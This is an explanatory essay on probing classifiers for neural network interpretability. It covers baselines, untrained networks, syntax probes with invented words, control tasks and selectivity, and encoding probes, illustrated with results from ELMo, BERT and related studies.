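# Probing Classifiers and What Their Results Mean

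## What is a probing classifier, and what is it meant to show?

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model that researchers train to predict some property of an input from a neural network's internal activations. The property might be a word's part of speech, the sentiment of a review, or the truth of a statement. If the probe predicts well on examples outside its training data, researchers usually conclude that the activations carry information about the property. The method developed in natural language processing between 2015 and 2019, and researchers now also apply it to large language models and to networks that model DNA. Activations are thousands of unlabelled numbers, and a probe gives researchers a score for how well a property can be predicted from them, though interpreting that score is much harder than obtaining it.

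### From a sentence to a score

Part-of-speech tagging means giving each word its grammatical category. In "The guard will record the visit", the tags are determiner, noun, auxiliary, verb, determiner, noun. *Record* is a verb here but a noun in "The guard broke a record", so the tag can't be determined from spelling alone. Dependency edges link each word to the word it depends on (its head) and name the relation. In the first sentence, *guard* depends on *record* as its subject, *visit* depends on *record* as its object, and the first *the* depends on *guard*. These properties were convenient to test because large collections of text with such annotations, called treebanks, already existed when probing began.

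A language network turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer uses the vectors it receives to compute a new vector for every word, called the word's representation at that layer. Much of the classic work on probing concerns two networks from 2018, ELMo and BERT. ELMo was a recurrent language model, which processed a sentence one word at a time, in both directions. BERT was a Transformer, which processed all the words together and learned by filling in blanked-out words. Both networks give *record* different vectors in the two sentences above, whereas older "static" methods, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each spelling a single vector.

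Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether BERT's sixth layer carries information about parts of speech. The experimenter runs a few thousand tagged sentences through the network and saves the 768 numbers that layer six computes for each word. BERT's own weights stay frozen throughout. The saved vectors and the tags form an ordinary classification dataset, in which each input is 768 numbers and each output is a tag. The experimenter trains a probe on most of the sentences, holds the rest back, and reports the share of held-out words that the probe tags correctly. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, describes essentially this procedure as the usual way to measure how far word representations capture a linguistic feature.

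The simplest choice is a linear probe. For each possible tag, it takes a weighted sum of the activations and adds a constant to get a score, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The output is softmax(Wh + b), where h is the representation, W the weights, and b the constants. With 45 tags and 768 activations, W holds 34,560 weights, compared with roughly 110 million in the smaller version of BERT. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) probe adds one or more hidden layers between the activations and the output, so it can pick up combinations that no weighted sum captures. If a word were a noun exactly when one of two activations was high and the other low, a linear probe on those two activations would miss the pattern, but a small MLP could find it. Liu, Gardner and colleagues, in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations*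 (2019), trained a separate linear probe on each layer of ELMo and BERT, and another on GloVe vectors to see how much the context had added.

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022), a review that papers still cite for the standard set-up, gives a notation for probing. The original model f learns from a dataset Dₒ of pairs (x, y) to map an input x to an output ŷ. Its representation of x at layer l is fₗ(x). The probe g maps fₗ(x) to a guess ẑ about a property z, and the experimenter trains and tests g on a probing dataset Dₚ of pairs (x, z). In Belinkov's example, f classifies texts by sentiment while g predicts parts of speech, which f never had to output. The probe's performance is written PERF(g, f, Dₒ, Dₚ). A different probe or set of tagged sentences can change the score even when the network stays the same, so a claim like "layer six gets 95% on parts of speech" leaves out most of what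 the score depends on.

### Surprise, in bits

Accuracy doesn't measure how much probability a probe gives the right tag. A probe that gives it 0.5 and one that gives it 0.99 may both count as correct. Several later proposals for improving probes therefore score the probabilities themselves, in bits.

If a probe gave probability p to the tag that turned out to be right, its surprise at that word is −log₂ p bits. That comes to 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 10 bits for 1/1024, and zero for certainty. Cross-entropy is the average surprise over all N words of a text:

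cross-entropy = −(1/N) Σ log₂ g(zᵢ | hᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the representation of word i, zᵢ is its true tag, and g(zᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability the probe assigns to that tag. Training normally adjusts the probe's weights to make this average small.

Entropy is the average surprise of someone who knows exactly how common each tag is and nothing else:

H(z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Suppose half the words in a text are nouns, a quarter are verbs, an eighth are determiners and an eighth are adjectives. The entropy of the tags is ½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·3 + ⅛·3 = 1.75 bits per word. A guesser who wrongly believed the four tags were equally common would have a cross-entropy of 2 bits, a quarter of a bit higher because of the wrong belief. Now suppose a probe that is given the representations assigns probability 1/2 to the right tag for three quarters of the words and 1/4 for the rest. Its cross-entropy is ¾·1 + ¼·2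 = 1.25 bits, so the representations have reduced it by half a bit per word from the 1.75 bits achievable with the tag frequencies alone.

A better probe might save more than half a bit, so on a large enough test set, half a bit is a lower bound on the information the representations contain about the tags. A perfect probe would save the full mutual information between representation and property, and Belinkov notes that one can regard training a probe as an attempt to estimate it.

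### Where the method came from

The earliest studies that Belinkov fits into this scheme used static word vectors, so they had no layers to compare. In *What's in an Embedding?*, Köhn (2015) trained linear classifiers in seven languages to predict properties of a word from its vector alone. These were its part of speech, the label of its dependency edge, the part of speech of its head and, where the data marked them, features such as gender and tense. Köhn compared each score with a lower baseline, from always guessing the most common class, and an approximate upper bound, from giving every word its own most frequent class. The upper bound reflects the fact that a word like *put* has the same static vector in the present and past tense. With skip-gram vectors, one of the word2vec types, the classifier got 94.4% of parts of speech right. Köhn interpreted this geometrically. A linear classifier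 of this kind divides the vector space into convex regions, one per class, so high accuracy means that most nouns lie in one region and most verbs in another.

In the same year, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, tried to extract facts about the world from word2vec vectors. Their logistic regression (a linear probe that outputs probabilities) predicted database entries for countries and cities that were not in its training data, with about 30% less error than an informed baseline. It predicted countries' telephone calling codes well, but did worse than the baseline on their numeric ISO codes. Calling codes follow geography, with those starting in 2 found in Africa and those starting in 4 in western and northern Europe, whereas ISO codes are roughly alphabetical. The vectors therefore probably contained some information about location,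 which the probe used to predict the calling codes. Indirect predictions of this kind caused a good deal of trouble in later work.

In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight classified the hidden states of a neural translation system to find out how much grammar it had learned without having any built in. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016), in *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, moved from words to whole sentences, and compared their method to the decoding of brain activity in neuroscience. They took sentences containing the word *school* and tested whether a classifier could tell, from a single vector for the sentence, whether the school was doing something or having something done to it. Two methods that average word vectors scored 48% and 49%, about chance. Skip-Thought, which keeps information about word order, scored 91%. All three scored 100%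 on whether *school* was in the sentence, so the averaging methods' failure was specific to the word's role. Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that Skip-Thought's success is harder to interpret, because a crude rule about word order could be enough to find the answer in sentences this simple.

The name "probe" for this kind of linear classifier comes from computer vision. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached probes to every stage of image-recognition networks and compared them to thermometers, which can take readings in many places without disturbing what they measure. The probes had the same task as the network, which was to predict an image's class. On ResNet-50, which classifies photographs, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block, and almost never rose along the way.

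It looks odd that a probe can do better on a later layer. Each layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can lose information about the image but never add any (the data processing inequality). Alain and Bengio explained the result with a picture of a lion, printed once as an image and once as hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the image. In their account, a network's layers put information into a form that a simple classifier can read.

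### Three meanings of "encodes"

The claim that "the model encodes X" is ambiguous. It can mean that X is decodable, that X is easy to extract, or that the model uses X. Researchers have often confused these meanings. Belinkov found early papers that treated good probe scores as signs of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of representations, often without defining those words. Some treated a linear probe's success as a sign of what the network itself relied on.

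A property is decodable if some probe, however complex, can predict it from the representations. The evidence is the probe's performance on held-out data, compared with how well a probe could do without those representations. Decodability is a modest claim, since even the bare text of a sentence makes its parts of speech decodable to anyone who knows the language. A poor score supports even less, because the probe may have been too simple or its training may have gone wrong. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), which probes language models' written reasoning, reports that some of its probes did not train reliably and does not conclude from this that the information was missing.

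To show that a property is easy to extract, the experimenter has to report something about the probe as well as its score, such as how flexible it was or how many examples it needed. The ResNet-50 curve is evidence of this kind because the probes were linear at every depth, so the improvement came from the representations. Using linearity as the standard of ease is a choice, and a different standard could rank the same representations differently.

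A probe's accuracy is no direct evidence that the network uses the property to produce its output. The experimenter trains the probe g after the network f is finished, and f's predictions play no part in g's score. The network could use any property that a linear probe can read, because its next layer also starts by taking weighted sums. But the information may be left over from earlier processing, with nothing downstream depending on it. Evidence of use comes from intervening, as in amnesic probing, where researchers erase a property from the representations and measure what happens to the network's behaviour. Conversely, a network's later layers may use information that no linear probe can find.

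In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research up to mid-2026, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call probes one of the most widely used tools for analysing representations. They say probing is useful for establishing that information is present, comparing layers, auditing a model for sensitive information and, above all, generating hypotheses to test with interventions. But they say it does not justify concluding that a model uses a property, that a property is absent, or that a model is safe. Under their definition, probing alone is not mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour, because it involves no intervention.

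They do accept the use of probes for detection. A filter that flags dangerous behaviour needs a signal that correlates with the behaviour, but it doesn't need to explain the causes. This is a little inconsistent with their warning against judging safety by probes. Perhaps the difference is that someone checks what a filter flags, while a safety verdict is treated as final.

Practice in 2026 mostly fits this picture, though the terminology lags behind. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers commonly use probe scores to shortlist layers and components to intervene on. *Frozen but Not Always Accessible* (2026) applies linear and MLP probes to frozen models of genomic sequences to test what information is accessible in them. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reverses the method by predicting activations from properties, as neuroscientists have long done. Yet *The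 Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) still describes linear decodability as the standard way to make precise the claim that a model "has encoded a feature", which makes ease of extraction part of the meaning of "encoded". Researchers also disagree about how powerful a probe should be. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) notes that some advocate simple probes and others whichever probe performs best, so it reports results for both linear and MLP probes.

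## What should a probe's accuracy be compared with?

A probe score of 87.8, Belinkov's hypothetical example, could be high or low depending on the task. In *What you can cram into a single vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained MLP probes for ten tasks on sentence vectors, produced by networks that compress a whole sentence into one vector. Each probe was trained on 100,000 sentences, with every class equally common. The table gives the probes' accuracies (in percent) for six of the tasks. The trained network had learned to translate English into French, and the untrained one had the same design but random weights.

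| Task | Guessing one class | Averaged word vectors | Untrained network | Trained network | Human estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 | 85.0 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 | 88.0 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 | 84.0 |
| Two adjacent words swapped or not | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 | 98.0 |
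| One word replaced or not | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 | 81.2 |
| Which of 1,000 words is present | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 | 100 |

A score of 87.8% would be poor on tense, because a probe does better with the average of the sentence's word vectors, which ignores word order. The same score on top-level phrases would beat both the trained network in the table and the human estimate.

### Lower and upper bounds

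The weakest baseline is the accuracy of guessing the most common class every time, as in Köhn's study. A probe that beats this baseline has learned more than how common the labels are.

Context-free word vectors are a stronger baseline. Conneau and colleagues used different main verbs in the training and test sentences, so the probe couldn't memorise them. Averaged word vectors still did well on tense because most verbs in a sentence share one. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence. For tasks that label single words, the equivalent baseline is the word's own static vector, or just its most frequent tag. Köhn used the most frequent tag as an upper bound for static vectors, but it is a lower bound for vectors that include context. Giving each word its most frequent part of speech is about 90% accurate on the *Wall Street Journal*,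 so a probe with 87.8% accuracy there would do worse than looking each word up in a list. Beating these baselines shows that context contributed something, but that could be grammar or just which words are nearby.

An untrained network has access to the same context as the trained one. If a probe scores higher on the trained network, the architecture and input vectors can't account for the whole score, so training must have helped. On the tense task, training raised the score by 0.3 points.

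As upper bounds, Belinkov lists human accuracy, the best published result, and the accuracy of a model trained directly on the task without frozen representations. If the directly trained model is more accurate than the probe, the text contains more information about the property than the probe recovered. The probe may have failed to extract that information even if the representations contain it.

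Human estimates can be misleading when software produced the labels. Conneau and colleagues used an automatic parser to label tense, subject number and phrases, and one author estimated the "human" bound by checking how often the parser was right on 200 sentences per task. A network trained to reproduce the parser's output scored 95.1% on subject number, above the "human" bound of 88.0%. They concluded that the network had learned to copy the parser's mistakes.

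### Untrained networks

The best-known result on untrained networks comes from Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. To find out which kind of training teaches a network the most grammar, they trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on language modelling, translation, reconstructing the input sentence and predicting the next sentence. They also kept an LSTM with random weights. For each network, they trained MLP probes to predict 45 part-of-speech tags and 1,327 supertags, which specify how a word combines with the words around it, and then repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences. The table compares the best recurrent layer of the untrained network with that of a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

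| Task and share of probe data | Each word's most frequent tag | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, all | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech, 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags, all | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 10% | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

With all the data, the untrained network was only three points behind on part-of-speech tagging and eight points behind on supertagging. With 1% of the data (a few hundred sentences), the gaps grew to about 20 points, and the untrained network did worse than the most-frequent-tag baseline on both tasks.

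A network that has learned nothing can do this well because random weights scramble their input without erasing it. Take a recurrent network without the gates and nonlinear steps of an LSTM. Its representation of word t is hₜ = Uxₜ + Whₜ₋₁, where xₜ is the word's input vector and U and W are fixed random matrices. Substituting the same formula for the earlier words gives

hₜ = Uxₜ + WUxₜ₋₁ + W²Uxₜ₋₂ + …

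Each earlier word passes through a different matrix, so the vector depends on which words came before and in what order. *Record* gets one meaningless but consistent pattern after *a* and another after *will*. A probe trained on enough examples can memorise that the first pattern goes with "noun" and the second with "verb". A probe trained on few examples is tested mostly on patterns that weren't in its training data, and it can't use random vectors to work out which patterns are alike.

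Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by giving probes one word's vector and training them to name a word a few places away. Every trained network did worse at this than the untrained ones. Similarly, in Conneau and colleagues' last task, training to translate cut accuracy from 88.8% to 58.3%. Since trained networks preserve less about neighbouring words yet do better on tags, Zhang and Bowman concluded that the trained networks' tagging scores reflect real syntactic features. They also found that the first layer beat the second on parts of speech even in untrained networks, so a difference between layers can come from the architecture alone.

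Memorising word patterns doesn't explain all of the untrained networks' results. They also scored 73.3% at detecting a replaced word, compared with 54.2% for averaged word vectors. Knowing word positions shouldn't help with this task, since the replaced word could be anywhere, and Conneau and colleagues did not explain the result.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found "responses" to photographs of people in a dead salmon. The test trains the same probe on B randomised copies of the network and computes

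p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies of BERT, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Every layer of trained BERT beat random guessing on the sentiment of film reviews by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The other layers still contain part-of-speech information, but much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives the random layers, so the test measures what training added. The sentiment result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it rests on 1,000 sentences and the later layers were starting to outperform the copies.

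In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attribute much of the untrained networks' success to the test data. In one standard part-of-speech dataset, about 90% of the test items were words that appeared in the training data with only one tag, so a probe could get them right from memory. Removing those items cut a linear probe's accuracy from about 94% to 80% on trained BERT and from about 63% to 26% on untrained BERT, which widened the gap from about 31 points to 54. Some of that increase may have little to do with context. Many of the remaining words were new to the probe, and untrained BERT gives a new word a random input vector, whereas trained BERT gives it an informative one. When the task was to predict whether a dependency edge links two words, the gap stayed small even after the removal, with accuracies of 66.5% on trained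 BERT and 62.7% on untrained BERT.

### Do syntax probes read syntax?

Even a score well above all these baselines might come from something other than syntax. In "the dog chased the ball", meaning alone suggests which noun is the subject. To remove such clues, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, replaced the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in an English treebank's test sentences with invented words. These were plausible words with the right endings, like those in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". The correct dependency tree stayed the same, so a probe that relied only on syntax should have done equally well on both versions.

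They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa (a retrained BERT) and GPT-2 (a language model that reads left to right). Both probes estimate how many steps apart two words are in the tree. One is trained to match the distances, and the other is trained only to produce distances that yield the right tree. The second probe's score is the percentage of edges it finds, ignoring direction and label. That score fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented words. All three networks still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than static word vectors combined with position information.

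The results were worse with the distance-matching probe. Its score is the correlation between true and predicted distances, and the baseline was the most common tree for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline shrank by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%. GPT-2 scored 0.580, just below the 0.584 achieved by linking each word to the next.

The result shows that these probes partly relied on meaning, so their scores on ordinary text overstate how much syntax they extract. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell did not conclude that the networks lack syntax. The probes were trained on ordinary text and may have learned to rely on meaning because it was available there. A fairer test would also train them on invented words, but the researchers didn't have enough such words. The networks also split unfamiliar words into fragments, and the probes used only the first fragment,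 which may have lowered their scores on invented words too.

Researchers often give a probe one word's vector at a time to keep it from working out the grammar from the rest of the sentence. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, tested how much of the sentence a probe could still recover from that one vector. Given BERT's vector for a word, a small MLP probe identified the next word 62.3% of the time and the previous word 51.2% of the time, choosing from 8,282 possibilities. For words two places away, the figure was 24.2%. These are conservative estimates of how much useful context the vector contains, because recovering a similar word, such as another form of the same verb, would help a probe almost as much.

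They therefore proposed the "context-only hypothesis", which holds that a probe learns its task solely from the identities of the neighbouring words, and argued that no standard baseline can refute it. Context-free vectors contain no information about the neighbours. Control tasks, which use random labels to measure how much a probe can memorise, don't test whether it relies on neighbouring words. Untrained networks do encode the neighbours, but a trained network might store them in a form that is easier for a probe to use. That possibility weakens Zhang and Bowman's inference, since a network can be worse at preserving the exact neighbours but better at preserving what kind of words they were.

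The hypothesis also provides another possible explanation for a popular finding about BERT, that probes for parts of speech do best on lower layers and probes for relations between words do best on middle layers. A word's immediate neighbours are easiest to recover from layers 2 and 3, while more distant words are easiest to recover from layers 5 and 6.

Cutting the probe's training data had clearly separated trained from untrained networks, but it did not help here. When Kunz and Kuhlmann trained probes to name the type of a dependency edge from at most 1,024 examples, probes on BERT's context-free input layer were more accurate than probes on its sixth layer. Easy cases, such as *the* depending on a noun, are quicker to learn when the vector clearly identifies the word. Doubling the length of ELMo's context-free vectors by concatenating each with itself added no information, but when data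 was scarce it made probes on them more accurate than probes on ELMo's first contextual layer.

It may be unreasonable to expect a probing study to refute the context-only hypothesis. Kunz and Kuhlmann themselves doubt that an adequate baseline can exist until researchers fully understand the network. A word's part of speech also depends largely on the word and its neighbours, so a compressed record of the neighbours' grammatical types is arguably grammatical information already. Kunz and Kuhlmann more modestly suggest treating representations as containing features that make a task easier or harder to learn.

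### Correlated properties and the encoding probe

As with telephone codes and geography, a probe may use meaning or neighbouring words to predict a property that correlates with them. *Beyond Decodability*, published in May 2026, gives the example of a probe that gets 85% of grammatical categories right. Most words nearly always have the same category, so the probe may be recognising words and inferring their categories. Relying on a correlated property may not reduce the probe's accuracy until the correlation fails in new data.

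One remedy is to give the probe the word's identity as well and measure what the representation adds. Another is the encoding probe of *Beyond Decodability*, which predicts activations from properties. It uses ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, and its score is the share of the activations' variance left unexplained:

UV = (sum of squared errors) / (total variation of the activations) = 1 − R²

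The experimenter first fits the regression with all the properties, then leaves one out and fits it again. The rise in UV is what that property contributes beyond the others. If grammatical category mattered only through word identity, removing it would leave UV unchanged. The contributions are also all on the same scale, so they can be compared directly, unlike accuracies on 45 tags and on hundreds of speakers.

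In BERT, removing either the syntactic or the lexical features raised UV, and the lexical features mattered more. The paper concludes that word identity does not fully explain why syntax can be decoded. The same held for wav2vec2, a speech network, whose results also show that a property can be easy to decode while accounting for very little of the representation. An ordinary probe on wav2vec2 identified speakers with 94.5% accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3%, with all classes weighted equally. Yet speaker identity contributed less to the activations than phonetic features did. In a version tuned to recognise speakers, phonetic features contributed almost nothing to the top layers, although an ordinary probe could still decode speech sounds from them.

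The encoding probe is limited to linear relationships, and like an ordinary probe it can't show that the network uses a property. The size of a property's contribution also depends on how many numbers describe it. The probe received word identity as a static vector of 100 numbers, and compressing that to 25 cut word identity's contribution in wav2vec2 to about 57% of the original. So the finding that lexical features matter more than syntactic ones is shaky.

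The independent contribution of syntax may also be overstated. A linear classifier predicted only 62.8% of parts of speech correctly from those static vectors, well below the 90% or so that Zhang and Bowman got from each word's most frequent tag. The datasets differ, but the vectors probably left out much about the word that the syntactic features could supply. Those features also included the word's position in the sentence, which BERT receives as an input. And the lexical features described only the word itself, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may come from the neighbouring words. Adding the neighbours' vectors to the regression, and treating position as a separate property, would help to show how much syntax contributes on its own.

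## Did the probe read the property or learn the task itself?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so some of its right answers may come from its own training and reveal little about the network. Hewitt's blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* gives the example of a camera. Someone can train a classifier to recognise objects in a camera's pictures, but nobody would say that the camera has learned to recognise objects. Similarly, if a network preserved every detail of a sentence, a powerful enough probe could learn grammar by itself.

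In part-of-speech tagging, a probe can take a shortcut by identifying the word and outputting its usual tag. The post describes a toy language with three parts of speech, and a network whose representations don't distinguish two of them. A probe given only this two-way distinction would make obvious mistakes. But real vectors usually also contain information that identifies the word, so a probe could learn each word's class from its training labels and score well on a distinction that the network never made.

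### A task that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe can do with this shortcut alone. They created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label from the real task's label set, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. They then trained the probe to predict these labels from the same representations. No network can have learned the labels in advance, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label.

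Take a language with only five words, and the sentences "The guard will record the visit" and "The guard will visit the record". A control task for it might look like this:

| Word | Real tag, first sentence | Real tag, second sentence | Control label, both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | determiner | noun |
| guard | noun | noun | determiner |
| will | auxiliary | auxiliary | verb |
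| record | verb | noun | auxiliary |
| visit | noun | verb | determiner |

*Record* and *visit* swap their real tags between the sentences, but each word keeps the same control label. For English, Hewitt and Liang drew the control labels from 45 tags, in proportion to each tag's frequency in real text.

A probe can't learn the control label of a word that is missing from its training sentences. If *visit* were missing, a probe that had memorised the other four labels would label five of the six words in the first sentence correctly and have to guess the sixth. The maximum accuracy on a control task is therefore the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus the share that did not but were guessed correctly.

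Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a probe memorises one tag per word and ignores the context. In the two sentences above, it gets 10 of the 12 real tags right (83%), because it must get *record* wrong once and *visit* wrong once. It gets all 12 control labels right, so its selectivity is −17 points. A probe with high selectivity does well on the real task but much worse at memorising arbitrary labels, which suggests that something in the representations made the real task easier.

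Dependency edges needed a different control task because the probe predicts the position of a word's head, and a fixed label such as "ninth word" would make no sense in a six-word sentence. Hewitt and Liang randomly assigned each word one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. If *guard* got the rule "attach to the last word", its control head would be *visit* in the first sentence and *record* in the second.

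For this task they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which takes two vectors as input. It scores word j as the possible head of word i by computing hⱼᵀAhᵢ, where A is a matrix of learned weights. A softmax over the sentence then turns the scores into probabilities.

### How much the probes memorised

Hewitt and Liang trained their probes on the first layer of ELMo, using 39,832 sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English. The table gives the part-of-speech results in percent. MLP-1 is a probe with one hidden layer, which had 1,000 units by default.

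| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The MLP beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real task, and memorisation could easily account for that, since the MLP also got 92.8% of the arbitrary labels right. The linear probe memorised a lot too, getting 71.2% of the arbitrary labels right with 45 to choose from.

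Hewitt and Liang then tried several forms of regularisation, meaning constraints on how freely a model can fit its training data. Shrinking the MLP's hidden layer to 10 units worked well for tagging, cutting control accuracy by 12 points and real accuracy by only 0.1. Ten numbers are enough to separate 45 tags but apparently too few to tell thousands of words apart. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, also helped at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging but sharply reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Stopping training early made little difference to tagging but helped the MLPs somewhat on dependencies.

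Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not help consistently. It made the MLPs slightly less selective on tagging. A likely reason is that dropout makes a model less likely to learn quirks of its training data that won't recur in new data, but each word keeps its control label in the test sentences, so memorising the labels still works.

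The dependency results were more mixed. The bilinear probe scored 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task, for a selectivity of 6.6. Here dropout raised selectivity to 16.7 and also improved accuracy. MLP-1 scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, for a selectivity of −0.7. Dropout raised that only to 0.7, while weight decay raised it to 6.2 but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points.

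Selectivity can't settle which probe to use here. Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe with selectivity in mind, and an MLP with two hidden layers was still the most accurate on dependency edges, at 92.8% against 91.0% for the bilinear probe. They concluded that ELMo contains some information about syntactic trees that a bilinear probe can't extract, and that researchers might reasonably choose an MLP in such cases.

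Hewitt and Liang also examined the tagging probes' mistakes. The MLP was better at telling nouns from adjectives in front of another noun, as with *rental* in "rental equipment", which the treebank counts as an adjective. But it often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as *Systems* in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. They suspected that the probe had itself combined separate signals for "is a name" and "looks plural". If so, the mistake reflects what the probe learned more than ELMo's representations.

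### Which layer of ELMo is better at parts of speech?

Several studies from 2018 and 2019 found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which seemed to show that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks and added an untrained network that started from the same context-free word vectors as ELMo.

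| Representation | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP-1 accuracy | MLP-1 selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from layer 1, which is closer to the input, and that probes use it to help predict the tags. This would fit Zhang and Bowman's finding that the first layer outperforms the second even in untrained networks.

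The comparison with the untrained network is perhaps more useful. On accuracy alone, ELMo's second layer looks no better than the untrained network, and with the MLP probe it scores 0.1 points lower. But the probes memorised control labels much less well from the second layer, so they probably relied less on word identity there and more on something ELMo had learned.

I don't think the table shows that layer 2 is better. Its selectivity is higher because control accuracy fell from 71.2% to 65.2%, while accuracy on real tags also fell slightly. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise. The control scores also show only how much a probe trained on real tags could have used word identity, not how much it did. Hewitt's post rightly says that the result "merely reopens the question". For dependency edges, the bilinear probe's results don't support layer 2 either, since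 the probe was 5.2 points more accurate on layer 1, with about the same selectivity (6.7 against 6.2).

### Is memorising a fault?

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) agree that probing needs controls but object to control tasks. They hold that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available because it gives the best estimate of the information in a representation, so they call the choice between reading a property and learning the task a "false dichotomy". Their specific objections to control tasks don't depend on that view.

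A lookup table with no learned weights can solve a control task almost perfectly. The table returns a word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If a share s of the test words occurred in training and the most common label is right for a share m of the rest, the table's accuracy is s + (1 − s)m. With s = 95% and m = 15%, its accuracy is about 95.8%. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that a control task is rather trivial and doesn't resemble natural language.

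This seems to me to describe the method more than refute it, since Hewitt and Liang built the task so that only memorising would solve it. Unlike a lookup table, which receives the word itself, a probe receives a vector and has to identify the word from it. This creates a different problem, because control accuracy then depends on the representation as well as on the probe. The same linear probe scored about 76% on the control task with the untrained network and 65% with ELMo's second layer. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the language model scored 74.5% on a control task.

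Pimentel and colleagues also question whether probes should be penalised for memorising. Knowing a language requires a lot of memorisation. For example, no rule would let a learner deduce that *the* is a determiner. Choosing probes by their selectivity favours those that are bad at memorising, which speakers must do well.

It matters whether the probe or the network did the memorising. If the probe learned from its labels that *the* is a determiner, its success is no evidence that the network treats *the* as one. But I think the objection to maximising selectivity is right, because a probe can become more selective by getting worse at recognising words, even when word identity is part of what the network legitimately represents. Reporting selectivity next to accuracy is much safer than tuning a probe for it.

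The objection about ambiguity is the most damaging. In a control task, every word has exactly one label, whereas in the real task *love* is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others. The control task is easier because it needs no context, but it is also harder because similar words don't have similar labels, so learning the label of *guard* doesn't help a probe predict the label of *soldier*. Selectivity subtracts one score from the other as if the tasks differed only in whether memorising was enough.

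In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on 19 snapshots of two Pythia language models, taken at different points in training, and gave every probe a control task. Selectivity was negative at every snapshot for two properties, the distance between a word and its head and the word's depth in the dependency tree. These properties depend mostly on context, so the real task was hard, while the control task required only word identity, which a linear probe could read easily. Yet selectivity on both properties rose steadily as the models trained, so a negative value is poor evidence that a network lacks a property. For parts of speech and named entities, control accuracy hardly changed during training, so subtracting it lowered the accuracy curve but barely changed its shape.

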